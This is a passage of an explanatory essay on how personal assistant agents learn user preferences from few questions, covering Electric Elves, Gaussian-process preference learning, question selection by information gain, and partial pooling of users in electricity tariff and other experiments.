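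Users could also set safety constraints, which forbade or required particular actions or states. Some users prohibited their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user who was sure to answer when in the office could require the agent to ask there. If the constraints ruled out every action in some state, the planning algorithm also ruled out earlier actions that might lead to it. All the users' constraints together came to ten, and they eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model. Many possible strategies remained, and no single user had been able or willing to supply that many constraints.

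Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four earlier failures recurred. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too soon. Some users adapted by arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting.

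The new version's designers supplied the costs, so it did not succeed by learning preferences faster. Chalupsky and colleagues mention only some learning of probabilities, such as whether a user would arrive on time. The project's success is therefore better evidence for weighing costs and planning ahead than for early accuracy. It suggests that an agent can manage with a poor preference model if its designers can estimate the costs reasonably well and the agent can postpone decisions without much harm. The designers were also among the users, so they knew a good deal about what users wanted.

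### Cheap mistakes, stated rules and free observations

Peters and Ketter reason that an agent that asks few questions needs to be accurate early. This reasoning is weaker when mistakes do little harm. If a mistake is no worse than a question, the threshold is zero or below and the agent should never ask.

An undo button can also lower the threshold. Suppose that users notice 80% of mistakes and reverse them at a cost of 3, while the rest cost 20. The average mistake then costs 6.4, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.69. But users have to notice the mistake in time, and one participant in the tariff trials did not.

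An agent can also make its mistakes less harmful by doing less. LookOut filled in an appointment but left the user to correct and save it. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A wrong guess then led to a small correction by the user instead of a missed appointment.

Rules that users state outright can replace many observations. An Electric Elves user who prohibited lunchtime meetings did not have to refuse several before the agent learned to avoid them. This works for preferences that people are aware of and can express in terms the agent understands. It would be harder to write a rule for how much extra to pay for renewable power under every combination of price, notice period and billing terms. Rules can also be too broad, like the blanket approvals some users gave coding agents.

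Finally, the agent may be able to learn without asking. LookOut watched its user work with email and saved a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a set time. Its developers had also trained it on about 1,000 messages in advance. When such observations are plentiful and take no effort from the user, a model that learns slowly may need more time but does not annoy the user with questions.

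Free observations help less with a yearly tariff, because the agent can watch only one choice a year. If a mistake is also expensive and the user cannot express the preference as a rule, the agent needs a model that predicts well after a few observations, even if they are free.

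## What can be learned from one user's own choices?

Gaussian-process preference learning is one way to get both predictions and certainty estimates from a single user's choices. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) starts with a broad range of utility functions the user might have. Each choice then makes the functions that fit it more probable and the others less probable.

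### From choices to predictions

Let f(x) be the utility of option x. The model begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before any data arrive. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, under which the utilities of any group of options follow a joint normal distribution. Chu and Ghahramani set its mean to zero, so no option starts ahead of another. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the utilities of two options x and x′ go together:

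K(x, x′) = exp(−κD/2)

where D is the sum of the squared differences between their attributes, and κ controls how quickly the similarity fades. The kernel is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. Two renewable tariffs that differ by a tenth of a cent therefore have almost the same utility under any function that the prior treats as likely.

The second step gives a probability to each choice. If the user's utility function is f, the probability of choosing A over B is

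Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)).

Here σ is the typical size of the random error in the user's judgement of one option, and the √2 appears because the user judges two options. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. The household in the first section that values renewable power at six points gave the renewable tariff a utility of −26 and the other −28. If σ is 1.4, then √2 σ is about 2, and this household picks the renewable tariff 84% of the time. If the gap were four points, it would do so 98% of the time.

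The third step uses Bayes' theorem to compute the updated distribution, called the posterior. The model multiplies the prior probability of each utility function by the probability of all the choices observed so far, given that function. The posterior has no simple formula, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities.

The posterior then yields predictions. For a new pair of options r and s, the probability that the user prefers r is

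Φ((μ_r − μ_s) / √(2σ² + V))

where μ_r and μ_s are the estimated utilities and V is the model's remaining variance about the difference between them. Suppose that the estimated difference is 2 and that 2σ² is 4. If V is 0, the certainty estimate is 84%. If V is 12, it drops to 69%. More observations can shrink V, but they can't remove the user's own inconsistency, so the agent will never be more than 84% certain about this pair unless its estimate of the difference grows.

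### What the prior contributes

The prior matters most when the user has made only one or two choices. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the user has chosen A over B once, where A and B are very different tariffs. The model gives an 80% probability that the user will make the same choice again. Now suppose C and D are tariffs the user has never seen, and C resembles A and D resembles B with a kernel value of 0.8. The model gives a 72% probability that the user will prefer C to D. If the kernel value is 0.2, the probability is 55%. One observation therefore affects predictions about many tariffs, but the effect fades as the tariffs become less similar to A and B. An agent with a high asking threshold would still ask the user about all of these choices.

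These figures depend on κ and σ. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that make the observed choices most probable. After three or four choices, many values would fit about equally well, so in practice the figures would depend a good deal on the designers' initial settings.

A more flexible prior does not necessarily improve predictions. Chu and Ghahramani also tried a kernel with a separate κ for each attribute, which lets the model learn that some attributes are irrelevant. On Boston housing data, with 700 comparisons and 13 attributes, this reduced the share of wrong predictions from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical dataset with 100 comparisons and 27 attributes, the share rose from 14.4% to 16.6%, a difference of only about one standard deviation.

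Across the five datasets, the simpler kernel got 12% to 18% of new pairs wrong after 100 to 1,000 comparisons. The researchers derived these comparisons from numerical records rather than from people's choices. The results support the method in general but are no evidence that it is accurate after four answers from a person.

Designers can also build what they know about people into the agent. In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm how each user wanted its joystick to work. They assumed that a harder push should cause a larger movement, that the opposite push should undo it, and that the same push should have similar effects in nearby positions. With these assumptions, the robot could learn a user's preferred controls from a few examples. It is harder to find assumptions about electricity tariffs that hold for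 everyone.

### Comparisons and ratings

The agent could ask for ratings instead, such as a score out of ten for each tariff. Peters and Ketter identify drawbacks to ratings, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that a person's rating scale can also shift from day to day, even after careful training. If a user gives one hotel a 7 in March and a similar one a 6 in June, the agent can't tell whether the second hotel was worse or the user had become stricter.

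Comparing two options is sometimes quicker than rating them and sometimes slower. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, participants finished each page about six seconds faster when they compared two examples than when they rated them. But *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that people took longer overall to compare web pages than to rate them, because they had to read two pages at more than 20 seconds each. Comparing is therefore probably quicker for short tariff summaries and slower for long hotel descriptions.

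A comparison also leaves out how strongly the user feels. "I prefer A" could mean that A is slightly better or that B is intolerable. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) let people indicate how much they preferred one option, and its model learned faster than it did from plain choices. The model in the previous section can infer strength only indirectly, from how consistently the user chooses. If the user can't tell two options apart, a forced choice between them records a preference that doesn't exist. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) describes a variant that allows for differences too small to notice.

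Comparisons don't show whether either option is acceptable, because adding 100 points to every utility changes none of the predicted choices. For example, a traveller who prefers a dawn flight to a midnight one may prefer staying at home to both. The agent can address this by including "do nothing" or "keep the current tariff" among the options.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest using both ratings and comparisons. Ratings are an efficient way to find roughly which options are good, while comparisons are better at ordering the good ones. Starting with comparisons can waste questions on pairs of bad options. Later comparisons can also give information about options they don't include. If a user prefers A to B and C to D, and then says they prefer B to C, A is probably better than D. They tested their method in simulation, where the goal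 was to pick the best few items from a large pool, which is easier than predicting every choice.

### How much one answer can teach

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues point out that a comparison provides at most one bit of information, which is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities (*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, 2023). Three perfect answers can therefore distinguish eight (2 × 2 × 2) equally likely kinds of user.

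Real answers contain errors. If a share e of the answers is wrong at random, each answer carries at most 1 − h(e) bits, where

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With a 15% error rate, the binary entropy h is 0.61, so each answer provides at most 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits. Telling the eight kinds of user apart takes 3 bits, so the agent needs at least about eight answers (3/0.39 ≈ 7.7).

One simple procedure comes close to this limit. The agent uses three questions, each dividing the eight kinds of user into two groups of four. It repeats each question, with different tariffs that divide the users in the same way, until one answer is ahead by two. This takes eight answers on average and identifies the right kind of user 91% of the time. Fixing the number of repetitions is less efficient. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer requires 15 answers to reach 92%.

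An error rate of 15% is realistic for difficult questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, they did so 1% of the time or less in the larger of the two studies. Choosing a tariff is a different kind of decision, but people probably make more errors on close calls there too, and close calls are often the questions that distinguish one kind of user from another.

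Careless approvals give the agent far less information. For the inattentive user in the second section, an answer about an action with an 80% chance of being acceptable provides about 0.02 bits. The agent would need roughly 18 such answers to learn as much as from one comparison with a 15% chance of error.

### Choosing the question that teaches most

An agent that can ask only a few questions should choose them well. A common criterion, which *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes as standard for preference learning, is expected information gain. Suppose that there are several kinds of user. Let p be the model's overall probability that this user will pick the first option, and p_k the probability if the user is of kind k. The expected gain in bits is

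h(p) − average of h(p_k),

where the average gives each kind of user its current probability. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is. The second measures how uncertain it would remain if the agent already knew what kind of user it was dealing with.

Suppose a household is equally likely to be green-minded or price-minded, like the two households in the first section. Renewable power is worth six points to a green-minded household and two to a price-minded one. As before, each cent subtracts one point, and √2 σ is 2.

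| First tariff | Second tariff | Green-minded picks first | Price-minded picks first | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable, 32 cents | Non-renewable, 28 cents | 84% | 16% | 0.37 bits |
| Renewable, 34 cents | Non-renewable, 28 cents | 50% | 2% | 0.25 bits |
| Non-renewable, 28 cents | Non-renewable, 30 cents | 84% | 84% | 0 bits |

The pair in the top row separates the two types best. If the household picks the renewable tariff, the probability that it is green-minded rises from 50% to 84%, and a second answer of the same kind raises it to 97%. The pair in the bottom row doesn't help separate the types. The agent can't be sure which option the household will pick, but both types would pick each option with the same probability.

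The example also shows why the agent should not simply ask about the pair it is least certain of. That pair might be two identical tariffs, where the prediction is 50% and the user would choose at random. In this case, the second term of the formula cancels the first. Bıyık and colleagues note that this term also favours questions the user finds easy to answer.

They tested this criterion with ten people who taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot was given neither the scores nor the targets' locations. It showed the person pairs of shots, and the person chose the better shot in each pair. From these choices, it estimated how the person's preferences depended on the speed and angle of the shot. Each method received 15 answers from each person, and they tested its predictions on five more comparisons.

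| Model and choice of questions | Correct predictions after 15 answers | User's rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Choosing the questions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, and so did replacing the linear model. A linear model can learn that faster or slower, or further left or right, is better, but it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. There were only 50 test answers in all, though the differences were statistically significant. Even the best method was wrong about one pair in four after 15 answers, in a task with only two attributes. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% confident would still have to ask about many of these pairs.

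The experiment doesn't show how many questions the selection saved, because every method used the same number. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, estimated such savings for robots that physically assist people, using 30 simulated users whose preferences depended on eight measured outcomes. Reducing the share of wrong predictions to 10% took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by expected information gain, and 413 with Park and Collins's method, partly because their method also learned how the robot's settings affected the user. At two minutes per question, their method took about 18 hours less than random questions.

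Most of those 413 questions were needed to distinguish options with similar utility. When Park and Collins tested only pairs with a moderate or large difference in utility, their method reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions. That figure matters more for many agents, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar tariffs does little harm. But 50 is still many more than a few questions per session, and the simulated users never got tired.

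Other results suggest that the saving depends heavily on the task. In numerical tests for *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a control system trained on 20 chosen comparisons performed almost as well as one trained on 280. In Park and Collins's simulation with the most outcomes, however, information gain needed more questions than random selection. They suggest that it favored unusual combinations for which the model had almost no data. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, argue that such methods are often not much better than random sampling in practice, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises the same doubt about training language models.

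The choice of test also affects the result. Bıyık and colleagues warn that random questions could look as good as chosen ones, or better, if the test consisted mostly of the uninteresting movements that dominated their data. An assistant's decisions are also mostly routine. If its designers measure success by the share of everyday decisions it gets right, the assistant should weigh each question by how often the answer will matter, as well as by how much the answer reveals about the whole utility function.

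### Observations that need no question

An agent can also learn from choices that the user makes anyway. A household that picks one of six tariffs on a website indicates that it prefers that tariff to the other five. This choice can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, compared with one bit for a pairwise question. But the household may have looked at only two tariffs. The other comparisons would then reflect the order of the list rather than the household's taste.

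*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) treats users' corrections of the agent's mistakes as a separate source of evidence from questions asked in advance. The agent asks only when it recognizes that it is uncertain, so corrections can also help when it is confident but wrong, for instance because the user's preferences have changed.

A user's correction seldom reveals the reason for it. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant drafts plans and emails and infers preferences from the user's edits. The assistant's instructions include an example in which a user removes Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact but keeps Tanya and Adam, who are both faculty members. The user may want to contact only faculty, or Tracy and Jack may have already replied or be on holiday. Each explanation leads to a different prediction for the next list.

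Research on robots has the same problem, because a person who pushes a robot's arm aside changes several features of its movement at once. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), earlier researchers reduced unintended learning by updating only the feature that had changed most. The paper proposes letting people move an object near the robot while the robot's movement stays the same, so only the object can explain the difference. A tariff agent could do something similar after a user undoes a switch by offering the rejected tariff again with one term changed, though this would mean asking the user another question.

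When the user does nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on whether the user was paying attention. Suppose an agent is 80% certain that a tariff switch was right, and the user undoes every wrong switch they notice. If the user notices 80% of wrong switches, the agent's certainty should rise to 95% when the user leaves the switch in place. If the user notices only 20%, it should rise to just 83%. An agent that doesn't know how often its user notices wrong switches could easily become overconfident.

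Positive signals can mislead in the opposite direction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a chatbot's answer but has no reason to copy it. A model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure will learn which answers people need to paste somewhere, not which ones they like. Later events can be clearer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests using returned purchases and cancelled bookings, which can expose a bad choice that the user didn't recognize at the time. But these signals arrive late, and a traveller may cancel a good booking because of illness.

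With enough data, some of this noise averages out. *UPSHIFT* (2026) learns from users' follow-up messages to a language model. Some follow-ups merely continue the task, so the method relies on a consistent pattern emerging from many of them. This helps little in the first days with a new user. More data isn't always enough, either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that feedback from chat logs improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

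### Starting from nothing with each user

Before its first observation, a model with a zero-mean prior predicts a 50% chance that the user will choose either tariff in a pair, even if the two differ only in price. Designers can fix that case by building in a preference for lower prices, but they have no general rule for how much a particular household will pay to avoid a twelve-month contract.

The model also can't learn about attributes that its designers left out. If a household distrusts one supplier and the model doesn't record who the supplier is, it will attribute the household's choices to price or contract length. In Park and Collins's simulation, leaving out a relevant attribute sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. But each additional attribute gives the model more to learn from the same few answers.

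More flexible models need even more data. Hejna and Sadigh report that neural networks trained from scratch on comparisons typically need thousands of answers or more to learn one robot task. They cut that number by a factor of 20 by first training the network on data from ten other tasks, though most of the answers in their experiments were simulated.

For tariffs, the most obvious source of such data is other households. The $106 and $101 tariffs in the first section differ in five respects. If each of these either matters to a household or doesn't, there are 32 kinds of household. Telling them apart takes 5 bits, or about 13 answers at best if 15% are wrong. If half of all households care only about price, the agent could check for that first and often stop after a few questions. But a model can't learn that proportion from one household's choices.

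## How does pooling users' choices reduce what each must be asked?

By pooling earlier users' choices, an agent can estimate how common each set of tastes is, so it can start with a better estimate than 50% for a new user. *Multilevel linear models*, a textbook chapter by Gelman and Hill, describes partial pooling as a compromise between complete pooling and no pooling, where no pooling means fitting a separate model to each group in the data. In a preference model, each user is a group.

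### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a new household would accept a cheaper tariff with a long contract. Earlier households fell into two segments. The first contains 70% of households and accepts 90% of such offers. The second contains 30% and accepts 20%. Before the new household has answered anything, the predicted chance of acceptance is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

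The household then refuses an offer. Members of the first segment refuse 10% of the time and members of the second 80%, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that this household belongs to the first segment falls from 0.7 to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.226.

The predicted chance that it will accept the next offer is 0.226 × 0.9 + 0.774 × 0.2, or about 36%. If it refuses again, the same calculation starts from 0.226:

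(0.226 × 0.1) / (0.226 × 0.1 + 0.774 × 0.8) ≈ 0.035.

The predicted chance of acceptance is now 0.035 × 0.9 + 0.965 × 0.2, or about 22%.

The table compares these predictions with the alternatives. A simple model without pooling starts by treating every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and predicts (a + 1)/(n + 2) when a of n answers are acceptances. A completely pooled model keeps predicting 69%, because one household's answers hardly change the average of thousands.

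| Answers so far | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| One acceptance | 67% | 69% | 84% |
| Two acceptances | 75% | 69% | 89% |
| One refusal | 33% | 69% | 36% |
| Two refusals | 25% | 69% | 22% |

With an asking threshold of 85%, the agent can act after two acceptances if it uses partial pooling. Without pooling it needs five in a row, and with complete pooling it never stops asking.

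For households in the second segment, partial pooling reduces the questions needed for other decisions. Its predictions about long contracts after a refusal are almost the same as those without pooling. Suppose the first segment accepts 30% of offers of a more expensive tariff that can be cancelled at any time, and the second accepts 95%. Before any answers, the agent estimates about a 50% chance that a new household will accept such an offer. After the household refuses two long contracts, the estimate rises to 93%, and the agent can act without having asked about more expensive tariffs.

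But a model that uses only segments never gives a household more than an 80% probability of refusing the next long contract, however often it has refused before, because 80% is the refusal rate for the whole segment. The agent would therefore keep asking a household that always refuses. To account for a household that refuses more often than its segment does, the model also needs a component specific to that household.

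### Segment and individual parts

Peters and Ketter built a model with both parts, which they call a mixed-effect preference model. It gives option x the following utility for user u:

f_u(x) = s_{z_u}(x) + i_u(x).

Here z_u is the number of the user's segment, s_{z_u} is the utility function shared by everyone in that segment, and i_u is the user's own departure from it. In the green-minded segment from the first section, the renewable tariff at 32 cents scores −26 and the non-renewable one at 28 cents scores −28. If i_u for one household in that segment subtracts three points from the renewable tariff, that tariff scores −29, and the model predicts that the household will choose the non-renewable one.

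Both parts are Gaussian processes like the one in the single-user model, and the model turns a difference in total utility into a choice probability in the same way. It can therefore predict choices between tariffs that no user has seen.

The segments come from users' choices. Many companies group customers by age, income or region instead, but Peters and Ketter argue that demographics are too coarse to identify like-minded people, and that online services often lack demographic data. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues found evidence for the first point in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (2012). They compared several models on 100 users' preferences among types of sushi, after training on 20 comparisons per user. A model that pooled users' data only through their personal characteristics did worse than separate models for each user, getting 26.6% of new comparisons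 wrong compared with 18.7%. On film preferences, the error rates were 30.2% and 21.7%.

### How the model finds the segments

The model has to estimate both each segment's tastes and which users belong to it, and each estimate depends on the other. Peters and Ketter solve this with expectation maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between the two estimates.

In the expectation step, the model considers each user as a possible member of each segment in turn. It fits the user's individual part on that assumption and calculates how probable the user's actual choices would be. Let α_k be segment k's share of all users. The user's membership of segment k is then

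γ_{u,k} = α_k × P(choices of u | segment k) / total,

where the total adds up the same product for every segment, so that the memberships sum to one. The worked example used this formula with the shares and acceptance rates already known.

The maximization step uses the memberships to re-estimate the rest of the model. The new share α_k is the average of γ_{u,k} over all users. The step refits the segment's utility function by weighting each user's choices by that user's membership, so a user with a membership of 0.9 has much more influence than one with 0.2. It also re-estimates the amount of random error in people's choices and the settings of the individual parts.

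Each round improves the fit until the procedure converges, but the final grouping depends on the starting point and may not be the best one overall. Peters and Ketter either draw the first segment functions at random or, if demographic data are available, start with demographic groups and revise them using users' choices. They found that three rounds or fewer were usually enough. Designers must choose the number of segments in advance.

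An example with three users shows how pooling choices helps a user with little data. The options differ in one attribute, which ranges from 0 to 1. User 1 has made choices across the range, and user 2 generally prefers lower values. User 3 has made very few choices, all among high values, and they agree with user 1's. The model puts user 1 in one segment with 89% probability and user 2 in the other with 84%. It puts user 3 in user 1's segment with 62% probability and in user 2's with 38%.

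The model can now make a tentative prediction about user 3's preferences among low values, which user 3 has never compared, by relying mostly on user 1's choices. The prediction is tentative because the probability that user 3 belongs to user 1's segment is only 62%. Suppose members of that segment would accept an action 90% of the time and members of user 2's segment would accept it 20% of the time. The predicted chance that user 3 would accept it is then 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 63%, so an agent with a threshold of 85% would ask.

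An earlier version of the model, in *Learning sparse heterogeneous user preferences* (Peters and Ketter, 2012), assigned each user to a single segment. It would have treated user 3 as a full member of user 1's segment and predicted 90%, so the agent would have acted on little better than a guess about which segment user 3 belonged to.

### The tariff experiment

Peters and Ketter tested the newer model on choices between electricity tariffs. They recruited 80 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.30 each. They excluded people who finished in under three minutes or gave inconsistent answers to the attention checks, which left 58. Each remaining participant had made ten choices, each between two tariffs drawn at random from 30 on sale in Austin, Texas, in February 2013.

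The researchers trained the mixed-effect model on some of the choices and tested it on the rest, over ten different splits of the data (ten-fold cross-validation). They compared it with one utility function for all users and with a separate function for each user. With only one or two choices per user, the separate functions overfitted and did worse than random guessing. The mixed-effect model was about as accurate as the all-users model at first, and became significantly better from about three or four choices per user. From then on the all-users model levelled off, because a single function could not fit users who disagreed.

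These results suggest that the gain at the very start comes from knowledge of the population as a whole. Most people would rather pay less, and an agent that knows only this will do better than one that knows nothing about users' preferences. It takes a few choices to reveal how a user differs from the average, so the segments and individual parts start to help slightly later. An agent limited to a handful of questions will have used most of them by then.

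The experiment can't show how much of the later gain comes from the segments. The all-users model has neither segments nor individual parts, so either could account for the difference. Accuracy was the same with two segments as with five, so the individual parts may have produced much of the gain.

The experiment may also understate how much pooling can help a new user. When trained on one choice per user, the model had only about 58 choices in all from which to learn the segments. An agent already in use would have long records from earlier users, so a new user's first answer could immediately help place them in a well-understood segment, as in the worked example. Peters and Ketter did not test this case.

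The sample is small, and the participants had no money at stake. Peters and Ketter also report accuracy only as curves on a graph, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge than its direction.

### GaSPK: pooling for many users

A Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate because the time needed for key calculations grows with the cube of the number of distinct options or comparisons, so ten times as many take about a thousand times as long. Peters and colleagues designed a faster model called GaSPK (Gaussian process Scalable Preference model via Kronecker factorization).

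GaSPK models the differences between two options instead of the options themselves. The choice between renewable power at 32 cents and non-renewable power at 28 becomes a single trade-off, t, of four cents more in exchange for renewable power. A user's opinion of it is a blend of several shared functions:

f_u(t) = Σ_c γ_{u,c} f_c(t), where the weights γ_{u,c} lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

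Each shared function could represent a characteristic such as frugality or concern for the environment. Suppose the environmental function gives this trade-off +2 and the frugal one gives it −2. A user who is three-quarters environmental and one-quarter frugal has an evaluation of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, so GaSPK predicts an 84% chance that the user picks the renewable tariff. A weight of 62% in the mixed-effect model is the probability that a person belongs to a particular group, while in GaSPK it is the share of one characteristic in a person who combines several.

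GaSPK is fast because it arranges the trade-offs on a grid. In an example from the paper, price differences can take 21 values and differences in renewable power can take three, which gives 63 grid points. An ordinary Gaussian process would use a 63 × 63 table of similarities, which has 3,969 entries. GaSPK's kernel multiplies the similarity in price by the similarity in renewable power, so GaSPK can build every entry from a 21 × 21 table and a 3 × 3 table, which have 450 entries in total. This structure is called a Kronecker product. When the number of operations in a calculation grows with the cube of the number of rows, it reduces the work by a factor of about 27. The grid stays the same size as new choices arrive, so training time barely increases.

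GaSPK approximates each user's weights by measuring how well each shared function alone would explain the user's choices, then rescaling the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' theorem for segments of equal size, so a user with many observed choices tends to get almost all the weight on one function, even if a mixture would describe that user better. In the experiments, an exact method was at most slightly more accurate and much slower.

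Peters and colleagues tested GaSPK on three datasets. For the first, they recruited 80 people and kept 61, who chose between two tariffs at a time from a set of 261 Texan tariffs.

| Dataset | Users | Options | Recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tariffs | 61 | 261 | 610 |
| Cars | 53 | 10 | 2,362 |
| UK elections | 264 | 8 | 7,392 |

GaSPK trained about as fast as a model that treats all users as one. On the tariff data, it was the most accurate model tested. This dataset is the closest to an agent's situation, because each person made only ten choices, mostly between pairs of tariffs that nobody else was asked to compare. On the election data, GaSPK roughly matched slower personalized models and clearly beat the all-users model. On the car data, the all-users model did well and the shortcut version of GaSPK was slightly worse, apparently because people's tastes differed too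 little for personalization to help.

The grid is also GaSPK's main weakness, because it grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The election data had 20 attributes and the full grid did not fit in memory, so the researchers kept eight, which still gave 30,375 grid points. They argue that people usually consider only a few attributes. This is plausible for tariffs, but the choice of a holiday or a meeting can depend on many more attributes.

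### Other ways to share

Houlsby and colleagues' model, which predates GaSPK by six years, also gives each user a weighted mixture of shared functions. Unlike GaSPK's weights, its weights can take any value, including negative ones. If a household reliably dislikes what others like, the model can use a negative weight to learn about that household from the others' choices.

The researchers tested it with up to 1,000 users per dataset. Each user started with three to five comparisons, and the models then received ten more. In some runs the extra comparisons were random, and in others the model chose them by expected information gain. The table gives the share of wrong predictions at the end.

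| Dataset | Separate models, random questions | Separate models, chosen questions | Pooled model, random questions | Pooled model, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 21.2% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| Films | 24.8% | 22.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| UK election | 33.8% | 33.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

On the sushi data, pooling helped about as much as choosing the questions well, and the two together helped more than either alone. On the election data, pooling helped far more than choosing the questions well. That dataset comes from party vote totals in the 2010 general election, so it is weaker evidence about individual people than the other two datasets.

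Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian preference learning for crowds*, separate what everyone likes from what particular people like. Their model gives each option a consensus utility and adds a weighted mixture of shared functions for each user. To handle thousands of users, it learns from a small sample of the comparisons at a time. They criticize methods that sort people into distinct clusters, because two people may like the same music in one genre and disagree about other genres. The mixed-effect model has a similar problem. It can give a user some probability of belonging to each of several segments, but it assumes that the user belongs to only one, so the individual part has to account for any overlap.

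Simpson and Gurevych also report the models' accuracies after training on either 5 or 20 comparisons per person. The data were 100 people's preferences among ten types of sushi.

| Comparisons per person | One model for everyone | A separate model for each person | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 20 | 65% | 83% | 84% |

Partial pooling was four percentage points more accurate than separate models after five comparisons, but only one point more accurate after 20, too small a difference to mean much. Its predicted probabilities were still better after 20 comparisons because it made fewer confident errors. In the worked example, pooling also changed the agent's certainty more than its best guess.

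The shared model did much worse here than in the tariff experiment, probably because people agree more about prices than about fish. These figures probably overstate how well every model performs. The researchers derived the comparisons from each person's complete ranking, so the data contain none of the contradictions that occur when people choose between real tariffs.

A second test involved predicting which of two arguments a person would find more convincing. The data came from 1,442 online workers, many of whom had supplied few comparisons. The full model was right 72% of the time and a single shared model 71%. Without its consensus part, the full model's accuracy fell to 68%. For people with little data, most of the benefit again came from what people have in common.

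### Users who resemble nobody

Pooling shifts the agent's estimate of each user's preferences towards those of other users, which improves predictions on average but worsens them for unusual users. Suppose a household accepts half of all offers of a long contract, and so fits neither segment in the worked example. It has a one in four chance of accepting the first two offers. If it does, the agent will estimate an 89% probability that it will accept the third and act on that prediction, although the true probability is still 50%.

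Calibration tests would barely detect this. If 5% of households were like this one and the rest kept the original proportions, the agent's 89% predictions would still be right about 88% of the time, because almost all of the households that accept twice belong to the first segment.

The individual part of the mixed-effect model is meant to correct such errors as evidence accumulates, but it can be slow. A simple version of partial pooling shows why. Suppose that the members of a segment value renewable power at six points on average, with a standard deviation of τ, and that each answer gives a noisy reading of one user's value with a standard deviation of σ. After n answers, the estimate moves from the segment's average towards the user's own average by the fraction

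n / (n + σ²/τ²).

When the other users are more alike, the model misjudges an unusual user more confidently. For example, a household might value renewable power at 12 points and give answers that also average 12. If σ is 4 and τ is 2, the estimate after four answers is 9. If other members of the segment are more alike and τ is 1, the estimate is only 7.2, and even 16 answers raise it only to 9. The model is also more certain in the second case. After four answers, it gives a 0.1% chance that the true value is above 10. If renewable power cost ten cents extra, the agent would confidently turn it down, even though the household would be happy to pay.

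Another source of overconfidence in the mixed-effect model is that it keeps a full probability distribution for each individual part but only a single best estimate of each segment's function. Its confidence therefore doesn't account for uncertainty in that estimate, which could be considerable in a small segment.

There is little direct evidence of harm to unusual users, mainly because the experiments report averages over all users. Simpson and Gurevych come closest, with separate results for workers who had more than 50 comparisons in the training data of the argument test. Accuracy for these workers was 74%, slightly higher than for everyone. But the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the arguments was 0.27, compared with 0.33 for everyone, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They suggest that people willing to make so many comparisons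 may differ more from the consensus, in ways the model does not fully capture. The correlation was also lower for these workers under the single shared model, so pooling itself may not be the cause. If their explanation is right, though, an agent's heaviest users could be among those whose preferences it ranks least accurately.

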